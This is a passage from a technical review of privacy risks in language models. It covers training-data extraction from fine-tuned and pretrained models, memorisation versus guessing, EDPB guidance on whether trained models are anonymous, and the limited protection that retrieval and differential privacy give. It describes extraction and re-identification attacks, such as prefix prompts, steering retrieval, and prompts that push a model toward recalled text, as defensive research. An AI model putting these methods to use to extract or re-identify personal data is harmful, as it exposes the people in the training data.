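Studies of fine-tuning data are more relevant to a hospital that adapts a model to its own notes. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) covers models that fill gaps in a text instead of writing from left to right. The researchers fine-tuned such models on 10,000 Enron messages, masked the email addresses and phone numbers, and asked the models to restore them. An attacker can give these models the words after a secret as well as those before it, so a test that uses only a prefix can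 miss some of what they may reveal. The researchers ran five passes over the fine-tuning data to make sure there was memorisation to measure, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much a single, lighter round of fine-tuning would leak.

### Recall or a good guess?

If a message is signed "Anna Verhulst" and other email addresses in it end in a hospital's domain, anyone could guess her address, so a model that completes it correctly may have memorised nothing about her.

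Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that guessing explains most reported leaks. They tested three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on personal details in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens before each detail, the largest model recovered 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. They also measured how much of each detail already appeared in the prompt. The overlap averaged 0.90 for the email addresses the model got right, against 0.50 for the ones it got wrong. For phone numbers it was 0.85 against 0.18, and the prompt often already gave most of the digits of the numbers it got right, for instance in a fax number. When there was little overlap, the success rate was nearly zero in every language.

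This weakens the figures for contact details. Subramani and colleagues didn't control for overlap, so some of their 13.6% is probably guessing. The objection applies less to the Enron result, because the prompts contained no names. But a model that has learned Enron's address format could still combine a common first name and surname and produce a real employee's address. Finding that address in the training text would show that it exists, but not that the model recalled it.

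The control used by Luo and colleagues can undercount memorisation because it discards as guesses any addresses that resemble their owners' names, even if the model memorised them. Their near-zero rate is therefore closer to a lower bound, and an uncontrolled rate is closer to an upper bound. Their models also leaked little to begin with, so the result may not carry over to models that memorise more.

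Other evidence is much harder to explain by guessing. A model would not produce a 100-word passage of a novel by guessing, let alone most of the book. Hayes and colleagues directly measured how often the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model would produce emails it had never seen. After 500,000 attempts, it had a 90% chance of producing 0.3% of the unseen emails and 4.4% of the training emails. The comparison is imperfect because the unseen emails came from a spam collection, while the training emails were Enron office mail, which may be more repetitive. Still, it is hard to explain such a large gap by style alone.

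A model that correctly guesses Anna's address can harm her as much as one that recalls it from its training data. But if the model would guess the address without having seen it, removing her from the training set won't prevent the guess, and differential privacy doesn't promise to prevent it either.

### Low averages and weak membership tests

Most of the rates above are small, and the chance of extracting a random line of training text is smaller still. But training collections are very large. Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses, and 1% of those would be 126,000. The average rate is also a poor guide to any one person's risk, because models mainly memorise repeated and unusual text. Anna's risk could be far above the average or practically zero.

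Extracted data is less useful to an attacker who can't tell which outputs are true. If a model produces a thousand plausible phone numbers for Anna and one is right, the attacker learns almost nothing from the output alone, but can find the right number by trying them. The same is true of card numbers. A diagnosis is difficult to check, so this uncertainty protects it better.

Membership inference also does badly on large pretraining sets. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran one of the strongest known attacks, which trains many reference models and compares the target with them. They used models of up to 1 billion parameters and more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack beat random guessing (an AUC of 0.5), but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

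A model that barely reveals who was in its training set can still reveal what they wrote. The AUC averages over all records, so it can stay low while a few records are badly exposed. A word-for-word extraction also settles membership, because a model can't reproduce a long, unique passage that wasn't in its training data. The study found no simple relation between the success of membership inference and other measures of privacy. The model with a trigger phrase that Che and colleagues built shows that the note can remain extractable even when an audit of its own text finds nothing.

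### When a trained model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information, so if a trained model is anonymous, its operator has no data protection duties for what is in the weights. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous.

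The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. A model can count as anonymous only if it is insignificantly likely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by probabilistic means, or obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the operator or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model built to supply personal data from its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never count as anonymous.

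A developer can support a claim that its model is anonymous with the steps it took to limit the personal data in the training set or to make the people in it harder to identify. Sanitising the documents that the finished model later retrieves doesn't support that claim, because it leaves the weights unchanged. An output filter mainly limits the personal data that queries can reveal, because direct extraction may largely bypass the chat interface. If the weights retain personal data, an organisation that deploys someone else's model, including one it downloaded, should have checked appropriately that the developer didn't process that data unlawfully.

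The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 still stands, but the criteria it relied on are changing. They came from a 2014 opinion on anonymisation, which tested whether anyone could single people out, link their records or infer facts about them. On 7 July 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which cites Opinion 28/2024 without withdrawing it. The final version is meant to replace the 2014 opinion, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

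The draft keeps three similar criteria and makes anonymity depend on who holds the data. The same weights could be anonymous for one organisation and personal data for another that has the means to identify people. To address the doubts about guessing and averages, the EDPB counts an inference against anonymity only if it relies on the data in question and nobody could have drawn it from general knowledge. One way to show this is to compare what can be inferred from two versions, one produced with the person's records and one without. This resembles comparing neighbouring datasets in differential privacy, except that the draft sets no ε. For a large language model it would mean training twice, which is hardly practical for each person who asks.

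Under the draft, an attack can succeed even if it works against only one person in a large dataset, so a low average success rate is not a defence. But the attacker must have good reason to trust the result. In the draft's example, someone infers salaries from a company's data and gets one employee's right, but this doesn't count as a violation because they can't tell which one.

A second draft from the same day, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), treats memorisation as a privacy risk in its own right and lists removing duplicates as a possible safeguard. The EDPB also warns that, with current techniques, developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model.

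## Does retrieved text suppress memorised text in practice?

Sanitising the documents doesn't change the model's weights, but models tend to reproduce less of their training text when the prompt also contains retrieved passages. The size of this effect varies enormously with what the attacker types and how much of the conversation the system keeps, and the experiments that established it did not use differentially private documents. A hospital that connects its model to a sanitised corpus may therefore get some protection for its training data beyond what the theorems guarantee, but it can't rely on this.

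### The original finding

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, discovered the effect with GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small open model. They chose it because its training text is public and includes the Enron emails. They tried two attacks, the first a targeted attack that sent 5,000 short prompts such as "My phone number is". They counted how many email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses from the training data appeared in the replies. The second, a prefix attack, used 1,000 prompts, each containing the first 100 tokens of a training email. They counted an email as reconstructed if the model's continuation scored above 0.5 against the original on ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much text two passages share in the same order.

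The table shows how much training text each attack extracted from the model, first with the attacker's prompt alone and then with various kinds of text placed before it.

| Text in front of the prompt | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Web addresses | Emails reconstructed from a prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 27 | 34 | 213 |
| 50 random tokens | 62 | 17 | 24 | 211 |
| An instruction to protect private data | 252 | 7 | 24 | 203 |
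| Retrieved Wikipedia passages | 2 | 2 | 3 | 70 |
| Retrieved doctor-patient dialogues | 2 | 1 | 15 | 34 |
| Retrieved emails from the web standards body W3C | 4 | 17 | 21 | 33 |

With Wikipedia passages in the prompt, the model gave out 2 email addresses instead of 245, and the number of reconstructed emails fell from 213 to 70. Zeng and colleagues concluded that retrieval can effectively protect private information in a model's training data. They suggested filling the corpus with public or carefully desensitised text to minimise leakage from the model. A hospital that sanitises its notes is roughly following this suggestion, so it could easily take their result as a guarantee that its training data is protected.

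The random-token results complicate that interpretation, because 50 random tokens, with no retrieval, removed three quarters of the email addresses. A short prompt such as "Please email me at" is a weak cue, and almost anything in front of it can shift the probabilities away from an Enron email. The same random tokens did nothing against the prefix attack, presumably because 100 tokens of the real email are a much stronger cue. Wikipedia passages did weaken the prefix attack, but it still extracted 70 emails. Someone who already knows how Anna Verhulst's note begins could try the same attack.

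Suppression also depends on the kind of document retrieved. When the corpus held W3C emails, the model still produced 17 of the 27 phone numbers and 21 of the 34 web addresses that it had produced without retrieval. The replies also contained 65 phone numbers and 66 web addresses from the W3C emails, so the system leaked about three times as many phone numbers with retrieval as without it. These counts are small, and the W3C emails suppressed email addresses and whole-email reconstruction as effectively as the other corpora did. Still, a hospital model that trained on clinical notes and retrieves clinical notes is closer to the W3C case than to the Wikipedia one.

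### Ten-turn conversations

Zeng and colleagues sent one prompt at a time. Real users ask follow-up questions, and most chatbots put the earlier turns back into the prompt. Khaderi and colleagues tested this setting with CRELT, a framework that tracks leakage turn by turn and counts a contact detail only if it was absent from the model's input at that turn.

They used three models that had the Enron emails in their pretraining text: GPT-J-6B and two from the Pythia family, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. The target list held 168,202 email addresses and 23,878 phone numbers from those emails. The corpus was 200,000 Wikipedia passages that contained none of the targets. Each conversation went as follows:

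1. The attacker opens with the first twelve words of a real Enron message, usually its header.
2. The system fetches two Wikipedia passages of 120 words each and puts them in front of the prompt.
3. The model replies with at most 64 tokens.
4. The attacker sends nine more messages from a fixed list, such as "Please call me at" and "My email address is". Each one triggers a new search and a new reply.

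The experiment ran 200 conversations in each condition and repeated the whole set with three random seeds. In half of the conditions, the system kept the full conversation history in the prompt. In the others, it cleared the history, so each prompt held only the current message and any passages retrieved for it. The table gives the average number of distinct real contact details disclosed per conversation.

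| Model | History | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Cleared | 0.51 | 0.13 | 74% |
| GPT-J-6B | Kept | 0.91 | 0.64 | 30% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Cleared | 1.68 | 0.29 | 83% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Kept | 1.77 | 1.09 | 38% |
| Pythia-12B | Cleared | 1.87 | 0.33 | 82% |
| Pythia-12B | Kept | 1.57 | 1.16 | 26% |

Retrieval reduced disclosure in every row, by 74 to 83% when the system cleared the history but by only 26 to 38% when it kept the history, as most chatbots do. With retrieval on, keeping the history multiplied disclosure by 3.6 to 4.9.

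Keeping only the last few turns did not reduce disclosure. Even a single previous turn brought it back to 104%, 112% and 125% of the full-history level in the three models. This is probably because a cleared prompt contains only two Wikipedia passages and "My email address is", with nothing to connect the request to Enron. If the system keeps one turn, the prompt also contains the model's last reply, which may already look like an Enron email. Khaderi and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, and they couldn't rule out another one for the Pythia models. Long histories made those models' text less predictable, so some of the extra matches may come from degraded output.

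They also tested whether an attacker could exploit retrieval. One attack first steers the search with queries such as "Enron employee directory Houston contact information", then asks for contact details. Two others build context around a named employee or a record format. Retrieval lowered average disclosure in eight of the nine combinations of model and attack, by as much as 66%, and made practically no difference in the ninth. So the reduction isn't limited to prompts that suit a model without retrieval.

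The exception came when Khaderi and colleagues repeated their main experiments with greedy decoding instead of random sampling, and with a cleared history. Retrieval then increased GPT-J's disclosure from 0.02 to 0.09 items per conversation, or from 4 to 18 items over 200 conversations. These numbers are small, but they show that the effect can change sign.

Some of the averages under greedy decoding also depended heavily on individual prompts. Without retrieval and with the history cleared, Pythia-12B disclosed an average of 3.4 items per conversation. Three of these came from two prompts that mention Enron by name, and all 200 conversations disclosed the same three because greedy decoding gives the same reply to the same prompt. Retrieval lowered the average to 0.33, mostly by changing the replies to those two prompts, so a different script could have given a very different percentage reduction.

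### Does the text have to be relevant?

To test whether relevance matters, Khaderi and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with random passages from the same Wikipedia index. With the history cleared, random passages produced 91%, 96% and 99.5% of the reduction in the three models. With the history kept, they produced 47% to 78% of it, but those results were too noisy to show whether relevance made a difference.

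At least when the history was cleared, then, the reduction came almost entirely from the about 240 extra words in the prompt, and very little from the retriever, the ranking or the content of the corpus. This is consistent with the effect of random tokens on Zeng and colleagues' short prompts. Khaderi and colleagues advise operators not to rely on retrieval as a privacy control.

### How much of it was memory to begin with

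Some of the disclosed details may be good guesses. With retrieval on and the history kept, 82 to 87% of the counted addresses ended in enron.com, and 93 to 98% of the counted phone numbers had the Houston area code, 713.

Khaderi and colleagues estimated that someone who knew the first six digits of a phone number and guessed the last four at random would produce a real Enron number 4 to 7% of the time. Of the numbers the models produced, 21 to 41% were real. Addresses built from names visible in the conversation were real in 2.5 to 3.8% of cases, compared with 37 to 43% of the models' own enron.com addresses. When they recounted disclosures without the addresses that anyone could have built from the visible words, retrieval with the history kept still lowered disclosure in all nine combinations of model and seed.

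These checks are good, but they fall short of the standard that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) propose in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. Under that standard, a match is evidence of memorisation only if the model produces the text more readily than comparable text that was never in its training data. They gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. The model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, so prediction without memorisation could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so prediction could account for only about 5%.

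Email addresses and phone numbers are closer in length to the 10-token test. A matched version of CRELT would run the same attacks for comparable emails that the models had never seen. Without this control, part of the measured reduction may be in lucky guesses. The prefix results of Zeng and colleagues are less open to this objection, because the rest of an email is much harder to guess.

### Competition between the prompt and the memory

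Zeng and colleagues explain their result by how models generate text. A model learns in pretraining to continue whatever text comes before, so adding two passages to a query changes the probabilities of the next token. At the start of a prompt, "Please call me at" could well belong to an office email, but an office email is a less likely continuation after two encyclopedia articles. On this account, the memorised text is still in the weights, and the extra text weakens the cue that would bring it out.

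Most of the detailed evidence on competition between retrieved and memorised text concerns facts, because researchers can put a false fact in the prompt and see whether the model repeats it or answers from memory. Irrelevant text can also stop a model from using facts it has memorised. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) took multiple-choice questions that each model had shown it could answer, added one to four irrelevant documents, and offered "unknown" as an option. On one question set, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 50% of the time and the open model Llama 3.1-70B 55% of the time.

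The models could still recall this knowledge if prompted. When the instructions told them to write out what they knew first, and to trust it over the documents if the two conflicted, the share of "unknown" answers fell to 0.5% for GPT-4o and 2.3% for Llama 3.1-70B. In a RAG system, the attacker writes the query and can include such an instruction.

Recent models show the same sensitivity. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and three other models with a sentence that contradicted a fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99% of the time when it came just before the question. This fell to 85% when the conversation already contained the model's own correct answer. That resembles the history effect in CRELT, where the model's earlier output also stayed in the prompt and memory had more influence. When the prompt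 contained the sentence but asked for the model's own knowledge, the five models followed the sentence in 6 to 71% of cases. All five also stuck more to memorised facts about popular subjects, which presumably appeared more often in their training data.

A model's choice between a document and its memory also depends on how reliable the document is said to be. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) told the open model Qwen2.5-7B either that the grass is "definitely purple" or that there was "an unverified rumor" to that effect. For facts of this kind, the model followed the firm claim 90% of the time and the rumour 14% of the time. Swapping one component of the model's internal activations between the two prompts reproduced 68% of this difference, compared with 56% and 30% in two other model families. This suggests that the wording of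 the prompt acts on an internal signal that helps decide between the document and the memory. An attacker could try to push that signal toward memory by describing the retrieved passages as unreliable.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) report the result most directly relevant to CRELT in *Memory vs. Context?*. They gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London" followed by a question about the capital, then inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question. For Pythia-2.8B, 128 tokens of this unrelated prose raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 29% to 93%. In some newer models the share fell because the models returned to the memorised answer, by as much as 28 percentage points in the Qwen3 family and 39 in Mistral's Ministral-3 family. Rephrasing the question alone changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 points.

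Two of the three models in CRELT are Pythia models, and the third, GPT-J, is from the same generation and was trained on the same data. Extra text seems to reduce larger Pythia models' reliance on memory particularly strongly, so the 74 to 83% reductions may not carry over to the models that hospitals now download. Answering a question about a capital city is different from reciting a phone number, but unrelated text can have opposite effects in two model families, so we can't assume that the reduction is a general property of language models.

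Random passages suppressed leakage in CRELT, but longer prompts aren't necessarily safer. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025), a study of models that accept long prompts, reports that when the prompt contradicts what a model has memorised, the model relies more on its memory as the prompt grows.

The models in CRELT are also small by current standards, at 6 to 12 billion parameters, and have not been trained to act as chat assistants. Larger models tend to memorise more, and in the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues they also relied on memory more often when it conflicted with the prompt. Chat training can make a model refuse requests for personal details, which would lower leakage with or without retrieval, but it made some model families rely more on the prompt and others more on memory. It is hard to say whether these differences together would make suppression stronger or weaker in a modern assistant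 than in CRELT.

### Why a reduction is not a bound

A differential privacy guarantee for the training set would cover every query and every record, whereas the 83% in CRELT is an average over 200 opening lines, one fixed script and 192,080 possible targets. Retrieval could produce that average by suppressing most records completely and leaving a few fully exposed.

Averages of this kind have misled researchers before. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) re-examined five defences without formal guarantees that had done well in earlier tests. The researchers planted records that imitated the most vulnerable data and adapted their attacks to each defence. They found much more leakage than the original evaluations had, and the defences ranked in a completely different order.

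The CRELT attacks followed a script, whereas a real attacker would read the replies, drop the prompts that produced nothing and repeat the ones that worked. Khaderi and colleagues did try one attack that adapts to the replies by adding words from the model's last answer to each new prompt. It mostly extracted less than the fixed script, perhaps because the added words broke up the phrases that worked. This result shows only that this particular adaptation was poor. Cooper and colleagues point out that failing to extract text with one procedure is not evidence against memorisation and does not show what another procedure would find.

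They also measured how large the gap between memorised and easily extracted text can be. Using a matched comparison with a newer book by the same author, they found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word, with near certainty, within 100,000 attempts. Retrieval could shrink the part that is easy to extract while leaving all of the memorised text in the model, where a better extraction method could recover it.

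Suppression also does little to lower the ε that a differential privacy guarantee would need. The memorised note is recited with probability 0.3 by a model that would otherwise produce it one time in a billion, so with δ = 0 a guarantee covering it needs an ε of at least 19.5. If retrieval reduced the recitation by 83%, the best average in CRELT, the probability would fall to 0.051 and the smallest possible ε to 17.7. If retrieval were as effective as it was against the 245 email addresses, the probability would be about 0.0024 and ε would still have to be at least 14.7. Dividing the probability by a constant lowers the smallest possible ε only by the logarithm of that constant, and the ratio between the two original probabilities is 300 million.

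An attacker can often make up for a constant-factor reduction in the extraction rate by making more attempts. If one attempt in ten produces a memorised note, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of getting it. If retrieval cuts the rate to one in fifty, the attacker needs 114 attempts for the same chance. An attacker with a copy of the weights can leave out the retrieved passages.

Retrieval does not reduce training-data leakage more as the corpus becomes more private. With no retrieval, the corpus is perfectly private (ε = 0), but in CRELT this setting nearly always leaked the most training data. Ordinary retrieval without a sanitiser leaked less, although it has no useful ε.

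### What a sanitised corpus would probably do

Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Khaderi and colleagues measured how much training text a model leaks when it retrieves from a differentially private corpus. Their corpora also did not contain the target text, and a corpus that does contain it raises further problems. For sanitised documents, the best available guide is what the private methods put in the prompt.

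The synthetic documents that DP-SynRAG generates from many similar originals read like ordinary medical replies, and would probably weaken an attacker's cue about as much as any other passages of the same length. Those generated from small clusters are disjointed and look more like the random tokens that Zeng and colleagues used, which cut the short-prompt attack by three quarters but did not affect the prefix attack.

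DP-KSA puts only a few keywords in the final prompt, and at small ε it often falls back on the model without any retrieved text. In CRELT, a model usually leaked more memorised training data without retrieved passages in its prompt than with them, so a hospital that lowered ε from 8 to 1 could increase this leakage. Nobody has shown that this happens with DP-KSA, and the size of the effect would depend on the model and the attack, but the existing evidence suggests that it could.

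The missing experiment would be simple to run. It needs the CRELT conversations, a corpus sanitised at several values of ε, and a control with random passages of the same length. If the random-passage result holds, the leakage of training text would hardly change with ε as long as the prompts stayed equally long and readable. Any change would most likely come from the sanitiser producing shorter or less coherent text as its noise increased, and an operator could get the same change by editing the documents without a privacy mechanism.

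## When the same text is in both the corpus and the training data

Koga and colleagues assume that the generator's training data includes nothing from the corpus. A hospital that downloads a model usually can't check this, because most developers don't publish their training text. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, needed to compare fine-tuning data with pretraining data, so they left out GPT-4, Llama and Gemma and used small models with public training sets. The assumption can also fail in ways that a search for exact copies would miss.

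### A hospital that fine-tunes on the notes it retrieves

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its model on ten years of notes and then has the model search a sanitised copy of the same notes. The corpus guarantee still holds if the finished weights are treated as fixed, but it doesn't cover what the model learned from Anna Verhulst's note during training. Because her note is in both the training data and the corpus, the bound on her total privacy loss is ε_T + ε_S. Ordinary fine-tuning has no finite ε_T, so this sum gives her no finite bound.

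Overlap also defeats the purpose of MURAG's separate budget for each document, because a generator that has memorised a document can keep answering from its weights after that document's budget has run out.

The hospital could fine-tune under differential privacy, which makes ε_T finite. Marek and colleagues measured how much such fine-tuning leaks when the data overlaps with the pretraining text or resembles it. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B, a model pretrained on the Pile, on six datasets. One was text the model had already seen in pretraining. Three came from a held-out part of the Pile, so the model had seen a lot of similar text but not the datasets themselves. The last two, German Wikipedia articles and chat dialogues with summaries, were less like the Pile.

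Their strongest membership attack compares how well the target model and a second model predict a passage. The attacker makes the second model by fine-tuning Pythia 1B in the same way on other data from the same source. Without differential privacy, the attack was nearly perfect on every kind of data. The table shows the attack's average AUC at ε = 8.

| What the fine-tuning changes | Overlapping or similar data | Dissimilar data |
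|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| The last layer only | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| A small add-on to the weights (LoRA) | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Vectors placed before every prompt (prefix tuning) | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.73 |

On book text from the Pile, the attack scored almost the same whether the exact text was in the model's pretraining data (0.76) or not (0.77). If this carries over to clinical notes, a hospital gains little from knowing that its own notes were absent from the pretraining data when that data included many similar notes.

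The evidence for a gap between similar and dissimilar data is weaker. Fine-tuning the last layer reverses the gap, and the chat dialogues alone averaged 0.78, as high as the similar data. However, three other sizes of Pythia also leaked more on similar data, by 0.02 to 0.10. The attacker's resources mattered far more than similarity did. When the attacker used for comparison the original Pythia 1B, which anyone can download, the scores at ε = 8 fell to 0.55 on similar data and 0.51 on dissimilar data.

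None of the results at ε = 8 contradict the theorem. Differential privacy limits the best possible attack, and real leakage can fall anywhere below that limit. When δ = 0, the two-error form of the definition caps the AUC at

e^ε / (e^ε + 1),

which is 0.9997 at ε = 8. Similarity to the pretraining text can move the leakage up or down under that cap without breaking the guarantee.

The results at ε = 0.1 are harder to explain because the strongest attack exceeded the cap of 0.525. It averaged 0.64 on similar data and 0.61 on dissimilar data, and reached 0.80 in one configuration. Since the cap is proven, something in the test must differ from what the theorem assumes. For example, the training code may add too little noise, or the member and non-member passages may differ in some way other than whether the model was trained on them. The same problem could inflate the scores at ε = 8, and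 it weakens Marek and colleagues' advice to use an ε below 0.1.

Private fine-tuning does little to protect text that the model memorised in pretraining. Marek and colleagues counted how many memorised pretraining sequences the model could still complete after fine-tuning. For most methods the count often stayed above 460, regardless of ε. Only prefix tuning reduced it noticeably, to about 430 at ε = 0.1, probably because it places noisy vectors in front of the prompt. Zeng and colleagues saw a similar effect when they put random tokens in front of a short prompt. Prefix tuning doesn't alter the weights, so an attacker who has them can leave out the prefix.

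### Auditing both datasets at once

An ordinary audit asks whether a record was in one dataset. Marek and colleagues propose a game with two:

1. The tester flips two coins, a and b.
2. The tester pretrains a model, and includes the record x in the pretraining data only if a = 1.
3. The tester fine-tunes that model, and includes x in the fine-tuning data only if b = 1.
4. The attacker receives the fine-tuned model, and in a joint audit also the pretrained one.
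5. The attacker guesses one coin or both.

The guarantee that the game tests depends on what the attacker already knows. An attacker who knows that x was in the pretraining data has to guess only b, while one who knows that x is in both datasets or in neither has to guess which.

The same game works for retrieval if the second coin decides whether x goes into the corpus. Fine-tuned weights are released once, but a retrieval system keeps answering questions, so the tester must also set how many the attacker may ask. The table gives the AUC cap for an attacker who has the weights, assuming ordinary training, ε_S = 1 over all the answers, and both δ equal to zero.

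| What the attacker knows about the note | What the attacker guesses | Limit on ε | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is not in the training set | Whether it is in the corpus | ε_S | 0.73 |
| It is in the training set | Whether it is in the corpus | ε_S | 0.73 |
| It is not in the corpus | Whether it is in the training set | ε_T | 1 |
| It is in both or in neither | Which of the two | ε_T + ε_S | 1 |

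An audit that tests only the corpus covers the first two rows. A system can pass it and still reproduce Anna's note for anyone who types the opening words. The system does this whatever the result of the corpus coin flip, so seeing the note doesn't help the attacker guess that result.

Training a large model twice for every record is infeasible, but a hospital that does its own fine-tuning could run the game with invented patients. It could write 400 fictional notes, put 100 in the fine-tuning set only, 100 in the corpus only, 100 in both and 100 in neither, and compare the four groups after a single fine-tuning run. Because the notes are invented, the tester would also know that no copy had reached the model some other way.

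### A private document with a public copy

A private document can be in the training set without the hospital's involvement. Suppose a newspaper prints part of Anna's note, a crawler collects the article, and a developer trains a model on it. The hospital then downloads the model and connects it to a sanitised corpus that includes the note.

The corpus guarantee doesn't protect the text that the newspaper printed, because the model can reproduce it without the hospital's corpus. It still protects the fact that this hospital holds the note, which the article may not mention. At ε_S = 1, someone who thinks there is an even chance that the hospital treated Anna can become at most 73% sure from the answers. The guarantee also protects the parts of the note that the newspaper left out, if they don't appear elsewhere in the training set.

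A passage recited from the training data can still look like a leak from the hospital. If a patient complains, the operator can send the model the same prompt several times without the retrieved documents. If the model still produces the passage, the corpus was not needed to produce it. If it doesn't, the source remains uncertain, because other documents in the original prompt may have led the model to reproduce memorised text.

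### Blanks filled from memory

A language model is good at filling the gaps that redaction leaves in a text. A hospital might remove the names from its notes and then use a voting method such as DPVoteRAG, which limits what Anna's redacted note can add to the answer. But if the model memorised the original note in training, all the voters could supply her name from the weights.

In an early test, *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) asked language models to name the people in 7,673 anonymised Swiss federal court rulings, and the models identified one person. GPT-4 received only the 50 most promising cases and named nobody, replying that the person was not present in the text. But on Wikipedia biographies with the name masked, GPT-4 got at least part of the name right in one of its five guesses 71% of the time. The models could evidently identify people who were prominent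 in their training data.

They then tested the models on seven rulings that they had linked by hand to news coverage. No model could name the people from memory. With a collection of news articles to search, GPT-4 identified five of the seven, though it gave the full name in only one case.

*Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) describes a system that searches background documents and fills in the masked passages of a text. On rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, Wikipedia biographies and synthetic clinical notes, it recovered up to 80% of the masked passages, and its accuracy rose with the amount of background material. For the clinical notes, a first search found 51% of the masked details when the collection held only structured patient records, and 88% when it also held the other notes in their original form.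 Redacting a detail in one of Anna's 20 notes therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can read the other 19. A generator trained on the unredacted notes was trained on all 20, although it can't look them up and has to rely on what it memorised.

Newer models identify more people from memory. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and removed the names. Without web search, three open-weight models named the right person in 15 to 28% of the interviews. Two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were right more than 93% of the time when they expressed high confidence, so an attacker would know which answers to trust. But they expressed high confidence in only a small share of the interviews.

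With web search, the best models named about 48% of the people. When all names of people, places and organisations were masked, at least one of the searching models still identified 85.3% of a sample of people whom the models had identified before. Replacing the details with plausible false ones worked better and halved the average accuracy, but several models treated the contradictions as transcription noise. Sanitisers that swap words may therefore give less protection when a model has already learned about the person, because it can recognise a false detail and ignore it.

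These studies mix memory with search to different degrees. The agents in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), for example, search the web and cross-check sources, so their success is little evidence of what is in the weights. The people in *AgentDoxx* had also published a good deal about themselves, which most patients have not. For hospital text, Maier's *The Text Beside the Image* (2026) is more reassuring. It describes a study that used fifteen programs to detect identifying details. Maier, one of the researchers, concludes that with enough detectors, replacing those details in clinical text "has become very safe". A generator trained on the original letters would be harder to defend against, because its training data included the names.

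### A sanitised text as a cue

Text in a model's training set may later become private, for instance when someone exercises the right to erasure under the GDPR. Retraining is expensive, so the operator might leave the model unchanged and supply differentially private documents through retrieval. Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, tested whether this would work. They randomly replaced the words of 284 Wikipedia passages under word-level differential privacy and prompted the models to restore the originals.

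One passage was about the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest. At ε = 8 per word, the sanitiser changed "59th edition" to "31st page" and removed the city (Copenhagen), the winning song and the singer, but left "eurovision song" and "2014". GPT-4 restored the edition, city, song and singer. Claude 3 Opus also named the presenters, who were not in the original passage, so their names must have come from its own knowledge.

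At ε = 12, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered at least one removed identifier in 94% of the passages, though this is a generous definition of success. On average it recovered 56% of the identifiers that the sanitiser had removed, and this fell to 27% at ε = 8 and 1% at ε = 4. Pang and colleagues attribute the recovery to the models having seen the originals in training. This is plausible but unproven, because they had to assume that the passages were in the commercial models' training data. When they fine-tuned open models to undo the sanitiser, those models did about as well on passages that the paper describes as unseen. Some of the recovery must therefore come from clues left in the text.

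Memorised passages help an attacker by limiting the number of candidates. Suppose a model has memorised a million passages, and an attacker has a sanitised version of one of them, 64 words long. Suppose also that each sanitised word is on average e^0.25 ≈ 1.28 times as likely to come from the true passage as from any other. Over 64 words, these factors multiply to e^16, or about 9 million, which outweighs the million alternatives, so the attacker picks the right passage about 90% of the time. Without the memorised passages, the attacker would have to search all 10^256 possible 64-word texts from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and a factor of 9 million would hardly narrow the search.

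The theorem about words still holds in this example, since it doesn't guarantee that a whole passage stays hidden. A guarantee for whole documents is stronger because it limits the combined evidence from all 64 words. Replacing one document with another can change the probability of the sanitised output by at most a factor of e^(2ε_S). At ε_S = 1, an attacker who starts with a one-in-a-million chance of naming the right passage therefore ends with at most a 7.4-in-a-million chance, however much the model has memorised. At the ε = 10 that Mori and colleagues use for DP-SynRAG, the factor is e^20, about 485 million, so the document guarantee no longer rules out identification.

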